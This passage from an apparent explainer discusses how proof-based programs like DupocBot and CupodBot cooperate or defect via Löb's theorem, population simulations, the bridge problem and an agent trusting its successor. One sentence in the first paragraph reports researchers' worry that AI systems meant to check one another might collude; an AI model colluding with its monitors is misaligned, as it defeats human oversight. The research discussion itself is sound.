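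Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation assuming the undecided searches fail, and 95.9% did assuming they succeed. In further simulations where programs had only partial information about their opponents, full cooperation appeared only above a certain level of information. These results depend on the chosen programs and payoffs. The researchers are also concerned that such cooperation could be harmful, because AI systems meant to check one another might collude.

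### When a self-fulfilling proof helps

Löb's theorem can make programs defect as easily as it makes them cooperate. When CupodBot meets its copy, let ψ be the sentence "CupodBot defects against its copy". A proof of ψ would make CupodBot defect, so by Löb's theorem ψ is provable and both copies defect. CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot because it cooperates by default, but it does worse against its own copy than DupocBot does. The results differ because the two programs are designed to take opposite actions when they find a proof.

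Choosing the right action isn't enough if the program's proof is about an action it then avoids. DupocBot does what it has proved it will do, so its prediction comes true in the game. DIMCID's proof leads it to defect, so it never tests how its opponent would have responded to cooperation. At the bridge, a proof of L likewise keeps a consistent agent from crossing. DIMCID and the bridge agent each avoid an action because of a conditional that is true only because they avoid it.

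Cooperation works because the programs' own actions make the proved sentence true, and those are the actions their designer wanted. The parent has no such self-fulfilling sentence, because neither a proof that a blueprint is safe nor the child's decision to build it makes the blueprint safe. Löb's theorem therefore can't supply the proof the parent needs, and only limits which reflection principles the parent can prove.
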